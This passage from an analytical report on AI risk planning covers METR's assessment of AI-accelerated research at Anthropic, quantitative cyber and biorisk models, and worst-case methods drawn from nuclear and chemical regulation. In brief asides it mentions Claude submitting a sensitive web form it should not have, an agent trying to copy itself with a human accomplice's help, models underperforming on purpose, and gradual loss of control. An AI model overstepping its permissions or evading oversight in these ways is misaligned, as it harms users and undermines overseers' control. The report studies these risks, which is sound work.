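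Doubling the rate takes far more than doubling the researchers' output. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers must improve algorithms three times as fast as before. They also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

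speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

Tripling the speed with no extra computing takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, puts the required increase at roughly 4 to 9 times at first, rising to perhaps 10 as researchers use up the easier ideas. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

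Under this model, if AI made researchers four times as productive, they would improve algorithms twice as fast. The yearly gain would be 3 × 9 = 27-fold, which is only 1.5 times the normal rate. A company could therefore reorganise nearly all its research around AI and still report that it was below the threshold.

### How the tests ran out

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. Its risk report that month therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR. In its May review, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It added that its own research had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

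In June, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks, some based on research work, to look for the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities. METR (2026) reported that the model solved some tasks that no public model it had previously tested had solved, and that finding the limit would have required harder tasks. But Mythos 5 still misread some subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this conclusion on the weaknesses it had observed, the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident judgement would require more time, tests and information.

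Anthropic used similar evidence in its August report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It still rated the risk from automated research as low.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team reviewed staff surveys and data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

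The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

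Small differences in the rate become large differences in the yearly gain, so the uncertainty is larger than it looks from these numbers. The table applies METR's figures to Anthropic's ninefold example. The 1.3 and 3 are the ends of METR's overall range, as given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the thezvi blog.

| Rate of progress compared with the past | Source of the figure | Gain in one year |
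|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic's example | 9-fold |
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's range | 17-fold |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 22-fold |
| 1.9 | METR's estimate from AECI | 65-fold |
| 2 | Anthropic's threshold | 81-fold |
| 3 | High end of METR's range | 729-fold |

A measurement this imprecise cannot show whether a company's acceleration factor is above or below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted August report. Anthropic's public statement that the factor was less than 2 was therefore correct, although METR thought the public version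 understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. Cotra, reading METR's public assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November.

METR's two conclusions about the July models are compatible. A developer should cross an early-warning threshold while the risk is still low, because otherwise the warning comes too late.

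### Meeting a threshold in advance

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

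One day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and written in its system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This doesn't contradict the filing, because the card covered a single model and the filing covered where the company's research was heading.

Anthropic uses expectations mainly because much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Benchmark scores reveal faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it, so a company that waited for proof would make its safety decisions too late for the models it was building. Acting on a forecast therefore serves the same purpose as an early-warning level.

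The weakness of this approach is that a forecast is harder to check than a score. The filing does not name the future models or give a size or date for the acceleration Anthropic expects. Forecasters also have a poor record here. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. An underestimate like this is a reason to act early, but also a reason not to put much trust in the next forecast.

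This declaration departs further from anchoring than Anthropic's May 2025 decision about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic based on the model's own test results. In November 2026 it added a scenario to its plans because of a trend, even though its assessment of its newest model tentatively suggested otherwise. The trend still consists largely of benchmark results, but someone has to decide which benchmarks to include, which period to use as the baseline, how much of the change to attribute to AI and whether the trend will continue.

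Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to a pause. Under its policy, the company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and have at least one independent outsider review its reports on this work. Anthropic says in the filing that it is still "evaluating the implications".

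### Judgement as the remaining limit

Ten days after the declaration, METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's collection. METR had originally found that the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled about every seven months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

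In one of the new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR's researchers would find useful, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding or mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but they have no such check for a choice of research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

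These failures support a strong inability argument about the first way of meeting Anthropic's threshold. A model that cannot design one useful evaluation could not replace a company's entire research staff, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to doing so.

They provide much less reassurance about the second way, because Anthropic's researchers can choose the direction themselves and leave the coding, debugging and analysis to the model, just as a human accomplice can pass an identity check for an agent trying to copy itself. The speedup then depends on how much of the work requires judgement and how quickly people can exercise it. If judgement takes up a tenth of researchers' time and AI makes the rest instantaneous, they work ten times as fast, which is about what Cotra thinks a doubled rate of progress requires. Benchmarks don't measure that fraction, so evaluators would have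 to study how researchers spend their time, as METR began to do through interviews and internal data.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

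It also means that readers can see METR's conclusions but not most of the grounds for them. Anthropic withheld METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, and the company's forecasts for future models. Each of these corresponds to a condition in the threshold or to the expectation that led Anthropic to declare the threshold met. Outsiders still have AECI, but it covers only the simplest condition, the rate of progress, and it depends on internal models. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, someone could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at their old pace.

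METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, which limited the harm from the redactions. By contrast, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But METR also reports that much of the evidence redacted by Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted this evidence differently, but they do not have access to it.

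Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one, and endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full case. A less drastic remedy would be to give a second group of reviewers the same access as METR. If they reached a similar estimate without seeing METR's, outsiders could have more confidence in it, even without seeing the data themselves.

### Planning for a faster pace

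For now, planners should assume that the leading developers' models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR's figure comes from a single company, but it would be risky to assume that a rival with comparable models gets much less help from them. A more severe assumption would use three times the earlier rate, the top of METR's range. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, so planners can't dismiss this scenario, but one year of faster benchmark gains is weak evidence for expecting it.

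Faster AI progress affects every other worst-case assumption, because it shortens the time for which a low score stays valid. Suppose a model's ability in some dangerous area used to grow fourfold in six months, and its developer tests twice a year with a fourfold safety margin. At double the rate, ability grows 16-fold between tests, and at triple the rate 64-fold. For a fourfold margin to still be enough, the developer would have to test every three months at double the rate and every two months at triple the rate.

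## How do you get from a capability to the size of a harm?

A test can show that a model makes an attack more likely to succeed. To estimate how much harm to expect, a planner also needs to know how many people will attempt the attack and how much damage each success would do:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Intent and resources mostly affect the number of attempts, because attackers must want to cause harm and have the means to try. A capable model mostly raises the chance of success, though more people may also try once an attack looks feasible. Safeguards reduce the share of attackers who get the model's help. Defences can make success less likely, as when DNA suppliers screen their orders, or limit the damage, as vaccines and backup systems do.

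In this invented example, attackers make 20 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. They succeed an average of 0.02 times a year, or once every 50 years. If a model makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed, the average rises to 0.1, or once every ten years. If safeguards stop nine in ten attackers from using the model, the average falls to 0.028. The table shows the expected deaths per year.

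| Deaths per success | No model | Model with fivefold uplift | Same model, safeguards stop nine in ten attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 100,000 | 28,000 |

An uplift trial could provide evidence for the fivefold figure, but not for whether a successful attack would kill 100 people or a million. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder leading up to a gate, whose height represents how difficult the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

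### Asking experts what a hacking score means

SaferAI, an AI risk management group, has tried to estimate the missing factors by asking experts. It began with a pilot on a single step of an attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) described a criminal group attacking a large American company. Experts were asked only how likely the group was to develop and deploy malware successfully, given that it had already broken in and had full access to a model. Forecasters in another study had put the chance at 25% without AI.

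The experts saw five exercises from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest one the model could solve. Their estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

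Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the questions. The remaining five had worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the scores meant. On the fourth exercise, everyone in one group gave a final estimate between 55% and 60%, and everyone in the other said 33%. The first group thought the model would help criminals a lot because many of them have little technical skill. The second thought that real malware work is much messier than an isolated puzzle. Both groups knew exactly what the model could do, so more puzzles would not have settled the disagreement. The researchers recommended uplift studies instead.

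*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the yearly losses from nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable institutions. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. A computer repeatedly draws values for these factors from ranges given by experts, which produces a distribution of losses instead of a single figure.

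No data directly connect a benchmark score to these factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, therefore uses expert judgement to connect them, as the nuclear industry does when it lacks data. For each factor, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then state how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. This procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence.

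Collecting estimates from experts is also slow. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

By the models' estimates, the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, which both panels assessed, the human experts estimated a much larger increase than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two panels nearly agreed on probabilities, with an average difference of less than 6%. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed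 with each other most about quantities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Capability tests help to measure the chance of success, where the estimates were most consistent.

In the remaining two scenarios, the modelled expected losses were lower with AI than without it. The simulated experts predicted that clumsy AI tools might slow down skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those for attacks without AI. This removed some of the highest values and lowered the average, so part of the apparent fall in risk was an artefact of the method.

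### From a laboratory trial to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) works through every step from capability to harm for biology. It considers "lone wolves" (one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation) who try to engineer a virus that causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.

In Righetti's hypothetical trial, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise an influenza virus from 1% to 11%. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The table gives the estimates before any new safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets.

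| Estimate | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.8%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,000–305,000) |

Only part of this increase comes from the trial result. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the success rate of PhD biologists, raise the rate for people without science degrees tenfold, and double the share of people outside the PhD group who try. If only the graduates improve, the central figures give an annual chance of about 0.5%, roughly a third of the full increase. The trial would not have measured the other effects, though they are plausible and Righetti warns that ignoring such interactions could greatly underestimate the risk.

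Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, reviewed the estimates. Their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 8,000. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had made their estimates independently. Their individual estimates differed widely, and some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. In an accompanying survey, respondents split into two camps over whether any known virus design could start an epidemic.

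The uncertainty also grew at each stage of the chain. The reviewers' typical range spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

### Forecasts that depend on a test result

Another method is to skip the intermediate steps and ask people how a test result would change their estimate of the final risk. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

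The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

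The institute later asked 77 people to estimate the risk before they learned the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices with AI did no better on the main measure than those without it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers differed by a factor of up to 200. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The new median was 0.2%, and the answers were closer together.

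Respondents also considered an imaginary repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Their median estimate of the risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. This makes sense if much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents or skilled attackers, which novices' abilities don't affect. If a third of the risk grew fivefold and the rest stayed the same, the total would grow about 2.3 times, as their estimate did.

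The two surveys' results are hard to reconcile. By the time of the second, o3 had met the condition that experts in the first had said would raise the risk to 1.5%, yet the median estimate was still 0.3%. The surveys used different panels, and the second also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that the experts gave more weight to a hypothetical test score than the forecasters in the second survey gave to a real one. A developer should be wary of basing a worst-case assumption on the first survey's fivefold increase.

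### Useful discipline or false precision?

Sceptics can point out that a calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative or limited in their methods. Multiplying several uncertain estimates produces an even more uncertain one, but readers could mistake a figure like 0.15% for a measurement.

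Epidemic attacks are also too rare for planners to correct the estimates from experience. If the true annual chance of an attack is 0.15%, the probability of ten years without one is 98.5%. If the chance is 1.05%, the probability is still 90%. Planners would therefore learn very little from a quiet decade about which of Righetti's two estimates was closer.

Murray and colleagues accept much of this. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and describe the results as illustrative. But they argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which a general label such as "moderate risk" does not. They also note that the methods used in aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop.

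The reply is convincing about the structure of the models. The pilot revealed a specific disagreement that researchers can investigate, about whether puzzles resemble real attacks. Righetti says the share of people who would attempt an attack is especially hard to estimate, and suggests that government agencies with private information may be able to narrow the estimate.

Comparisons are also more reliable than totals, because some of the unknown factors cancel out. In the invented example, the safeguards cut expected deaths by 72% whether a successful attack kills 100 people or a million. A developer can use that figure to compare two safeguards without knowing how deadly the attack would be, but not to decide how many deaths to plan for. The models do much less to narrow down that total.

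The SaferAI models also leave out factors that matter for a worst case. They assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, and they don't include new defences that organisations might adopt in response to AI. Both choices tend to raise the estimated losses. But the models can't cover entirely new kinds of attack, so they underestimate the total risk.

### How an average hides the worst outcomes

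Suppose one hazard kills 1,000 people every year, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 100 million. Both cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. A health service could plan for the first from experience, but the second would overwhelm it. Anyone who saw only the average would not know which to prepare for.

Real estimates have the same problem. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply that an epidemic kills between 1 million and 4.5 million people on average. Without the rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the average therefore comes from these rare epidemics, and experts disagree most about those. The surveyed forecasters thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than the historical record of natural ones implies.

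Righetti's 2,000 expected deaths a year is the median of many simulations, which is less affected by the high values than a mean would be. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (symmetrical when plotted in powers of ten), the published range implies a mean of about 9,000, more than four times the median. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, a few very high values pulled the human experts' mean above the 75th percentile of the distribution.

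Murray and colleagues asked experts about uncertainty in average losses. They acknowledge that people find it hard to judge extreme outcomes intuitively, and suggest modelling those outcomes separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

A regulator could use that probability to decide how severe a harm developers must plan for. It might require them to plan for any outcome with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. In the invented example, suppose one success in a hundred kills more than a million people. Without the model, the annual chance of this is about 1 in 5,000 (0.02 × 0.01), so developers could leave it out. With fivefold uplift, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01), and they would have to include it.

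Under this rule, a test result can bring a more severe outcome into the worst-case assumption, but only if someone has separately estimated how severe successes tend to be. The result also depends on the cut-off the regulator chooses. A cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would have included the disaster even without the model. Legal definitions of catastrophe, such as California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, don't settle how large a harm to plan for, because they specify only the smallest harm that counts.

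Forecasts for such a rule are becoming easier to produce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) introduced a dashboard on which several AI models estimate the chances of catastrophe. According to the project's own page, the models update their forecasts weekly and can cover many levels of severity. They now approach the accuracy of superforecasters on an established benchmark. But that benchmark can score only questions whose answers are known, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the models are about disasters that have never happened. SaferAI's simulated experts also gave ranges that were too narrow in some scenarios, which is a problem because a severity rule depends on the extremes of those ranges.

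For some harms, nobody can defensibly estimate how bad a success would be. A regulator then has to choose the severity directly, as HSE's assessors do for a suspected carcinogen. A low score on a capability test doesn't justify choosing a milder outcome, because the score is evidence about how likely success is, not how much harm it would cause.

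## What about harms that no test covers, and what else could set the worst case?

Anchoring can add a harm to the worst-case assumption only if someone has written a test for the ability that harm depends on. Evaluators have many tests for hacking and biology, but few for harms that don't depend on one model's unusual ability.

Some harms have no test because nobody has thought of them, which is what HSE calls ignorance.

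Other harms come from many AI systems acting at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each let an AI agent pay their bills, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about ten companies have one each day. If all the companies use the same model and the errors come from a shared fault, nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 1,000 fail to pay. Testing one agent would show a 1% daily error rate in both cases. Bengio and colleagues warn that evaluations of individual systems might miss such effects, and call for adversarial tests of several agents working together.

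They also describe a gradual loss of control, in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. No single model causes this, and each step may look sensible to the company or ministry that takes it. California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover it either, because it requires the harm to come from a single incident.

Serious harm also doesn't always require unusual ability. Making fake sexual images no longer requires a leading model, and Bengio and colleagues cite a UNICEF finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into such images within a year. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Any model that can use a browser can do this, so a capability test would not have revealed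 the danger, which came from the model's tendency to do it.

### When a missing test looks like a clean result

A developer can truthfully report that no test found a dangerous ability whether it tested for eight harms and got low scores on all of them or ran no tests. Someone who reads only the results cannot tell whether a harm is missing because the developer judged it impossible, forgot it or had no way to test for it.

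In the invented example from the first section, a failed test lowered the probability of a dangerous capability from 50% to 29%. If nobody runs a test, the probability stays at 50%. Developers could make untested harms visible by publishing their list of harms before the results and stating what they assume about each one they did not test. The EU Code does part of this by keeping four risks on every company's list regardless of the scores.

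### What chemical companies left out

British regulations from 1984 required the operators of major chemical sites to write safety reports. Welsh writes in *Assessment of the Predictive Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports* that HSE, the safety regulator where he worked, found that companies writing the first reports often dismissed severe but unlikely accidents as "non credible" without justifying the claim, and so never worked out the consequences. HSE warns against this reasoning in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988): "Remote risk is not the same as no risk at all."

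Companies also often assumed that their safety systems would never fail. A company that assumes a valve will always close within a minute, for example, only has to plan for a one-minute leak. These omissions also affected people outside the site, because they left gaps in the information needed for emergency plans and public warnings.

Welsh adds that many companies had done far more analysis than they put in their reports. HSE wrote guidance for its assessors based on the common failings, and most reports had addressed those failings satisfactorily by their nine-year review.

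AI developers also write their own safety arguments. A good test gives them a better reason to set a harm aside than those chemical companies had, but without a test, the claim that "the model can't do this" is as unsupported as "non credible" was. The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms shows that assuming safeguards always work is just as risky in AI. Outside reviewers would probably catch fewer omissions in AI safety arguments than HSE's assessors could in chemical companies' reports. The assessors knew what a chlorine leak does and could notice that a report had left one out, but nobody has a comparable list of AI harms.

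### From the maximum credible accident to Fukushima

In the 1950s, companies that wanted to build a nuclear reactor in the United States had to describe its "maximum credible accident". *Petition for Rule Making Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019) defines this as the credible accident with the most severe consequences. Companies generally assumed that much of the reactor core had melted, but they also made the optimistic assumption that the containment building around it held.

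In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the regulator, complained of "a wide variation" in these estimates, which it blamed more on differences in engineering judgement than on differences between reactors. In 1962 it published interim standard limits for the radiation dose that people nearby might receive. When Parillo wrote his petition in 2019, the limit for new reactors was still 25 rem, though measured differently. Parillo was an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor, and had by then spent more than ten years trying to get colleagues to revise the limits.

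As well as relying on the credible accident, the AEC required a minimum distance between reactors and large population centres, partly because worse accidents were "conceivable, although highly improbable". This distance protects people even from accidents that nobody has described.

Regulators then required each plant to withstand its design basis, which *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) calls a "prescribed limiting set of accidents". *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011) traces how this approach developed. A 1975 study estimated the frequency and consequences of possible accidents, whether or not they were in the design basis. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. A review of the accident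 recommended expanding the design basis and relying much more on quantitative risk analysis. The NRC imposed about 120 actions per plant but kept the basic approach. It dealt with later worries, such as a complete loss of mains and backup power, through separate rules, and left some measures against severe accidents voluntary.

In 2011 a tsunami far larger than the one in its design basis struck the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan. The NRC asked Miller and colleagues to draw lessons for American plants. They thought a similar accident was unlikely in the United States, but they called the American rules a "patchwork" and found that the NRC paid much more attention to design-basis accidents than to severe ones. They considered the NRC's approach "incomplete without a strong program for dealing with the unexpected". They recommended that plants reassess their protection against floods and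 earthquakes, and that the NRC write formal requirements for accidents beyond the design basis.

Inspectors and engineers also use a list of credible accidents to decide where to spend their time. If an AI developer lists only the harms that its tests have confirmed, its staff will probably neglect the rest. Nuclear regulators were also slow to revise their assumptions. In 1981 the NRC postponed new rules on where to build reactors until it had better research, and it settled the remaining issue 15 years later (NRC, 1996). AI developers can rewrite their frameworks within months, which helps them respond to new evidence but also makes it easier to weaken a commitment.

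The nuclear case differs from AI in two important ways. Reactor engineers could estimate how often pumps and valves fail, and earthquakes don't look for weak points as attackers do. Nuclear regulators also assumed a melted core from the start, without waiting for a test to show that one was possible. Anchoring assumes much less at the outset, so the warning in the nuclear record comes from a more cautious method.

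### The alternatives compared

Every other way of choosing a worst case has gaps too.

| Method | Evidence | How it tends to err | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Capability tests | Leaves out untested harms and abilities that evaluators fail to draw out | Testing every new model |
| Planning scenarios | Expert judgement and past emergencies | Prepares for a familiar disaster and leaves out extremes | Preparing for each scenario |
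| Trend extrapolation | Past test results | Misses changes of pace and abilities nobody measured | Safeguards that start early |
| Theory-led hazard analysis | Reasoning about causes | Overlooks some routes to harm and includes others that would never work | Experts' time and some needless precautions |
| Compute thresholds | Computing power used in training | Catches harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones | Compliance for every model above the line |
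| Incident reports | Harms and near misses | Arrive late and incomplete | Monitoring, plus the harm already done |

### Britain's reasonable worst case

The UK Government plans for emergencies using its *National Risk Register 2026*, which covers risks from floods to terrorism. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* describes each entry as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials estimate the chance of an attack over two years, and of an accident or natural hazard over five. Outside experts then challenge the estimates.

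In this system, a test result can change a scenario's estimated likelihood without changing whether planners prepare for it. By Righetti's central figures, the chance that lone attackers cause an epidemic within two years is about 0.3% without the AI help in that hypothetical trial and 2.1% with it. That increase would move the risk up one band on the register's scale, from 0.2–1% to 1–5%, but the scenario would have been in the plans either way.

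The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. The 2026 register has a new scenario in which an attacker disables a water company's control systems, and recovery could take several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Storing water would help a hospital during such an attack whether or not AI wrote the malware.

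COVID-19 exposed weaknesses in this method. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) found that Britain had relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic influenza, and had planned more for coping with a disease than for stopping its spread. According to NHS Providers (2024), the inquiry recommended replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios. Even a severe enough scenario doesn't guarantee action. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* says all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of people could be infected, yet it calls February 2020 "a lost month". An if-then commitment has an advantage here because it specifies the response as well as the danger.

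The register has also been slow to include AI. In 2023 its concerns about AI were misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. The government now treats AI as a "chronic" risk, one of 26 long-term problems in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). This approach suits gradual harms better than a capability test does, but it suits sudden harms less well. Scenarios about losing control of AI are in a separate register kept by the technology department, according to Jarvis (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question.

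AI could also improve a lot within the two-year period that the register uses for attacks. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow about 34-fold in that time.

### Extrapolating to the end of a model's service life

People may use a model for years after its developer tests it, so a planner could ask what the model will be able to do on its last day in service. Suppose it can handle two-hour hacking tasks at release, and better tools and cheaper computing double that length every six months. After 18 months, it can handle 16-hour tasks. An open-weight model has no fixed end of service, so the planner has to choose a date.

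AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months describes progress across successive new models, so it helps with planning for the whole market but does not predict how much one model will improve after release.

Planners can use extrapolation to act before a danger arrives, as Anthropic did when it declared its automated-research threshold met based on what it expected. But they can't extrapolate an ability that no one has measured.

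### Reasoning from causes

In theory-led hazard analysis, an analyst starts with a harm and works back to what would have to go wrong. For the 1,000 companies with bill-paying agents, the analyst would ask what could make every agent fail on the same day. One possible cause is a faulty update, and the companies could guard against it without any capability test by installing updates on different days. According to Bengio and colleagues, structured methods of this kind are used in nuclear safety and flight control for harms that have not yet happened, but AI developers do not yet use them widely.

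Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues that the company's models that summer posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It does not cover threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role, so those need a separate analysis.

A theory can also be right but too vague to use. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* predicted that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 fit that prediction, since attackers exploited familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, but a water company could not have used it to decide what to protect. A clever analyst can make almost any disaster sound possible, so HSE's demand for a "good reason" is still needed to decide which theories to act on.

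### Counting computing power

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, and a model cannot lower it by underperforming on purpose. The threshold applies even if nobody has imagined the harm, but it gives no information about which harm to plan for.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below California's threshold. The threshold also doesn't count computing power used after training, which can raise a model's hacking ability considerably.

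Nuclear regulators faced a similar choice between a crude rule and a detailed calculation. According to Parillo, some at the NRC worried in the late 1970s that engineers could make almost any site look acceptable on paper by adding safety systems. A task force recommended fixed distances instead, but many people objected and the NRC kept the calculations. Fixed rules are harder to argue away, but they treat very different reactors, or AI models, alike.

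### What incidents reveal

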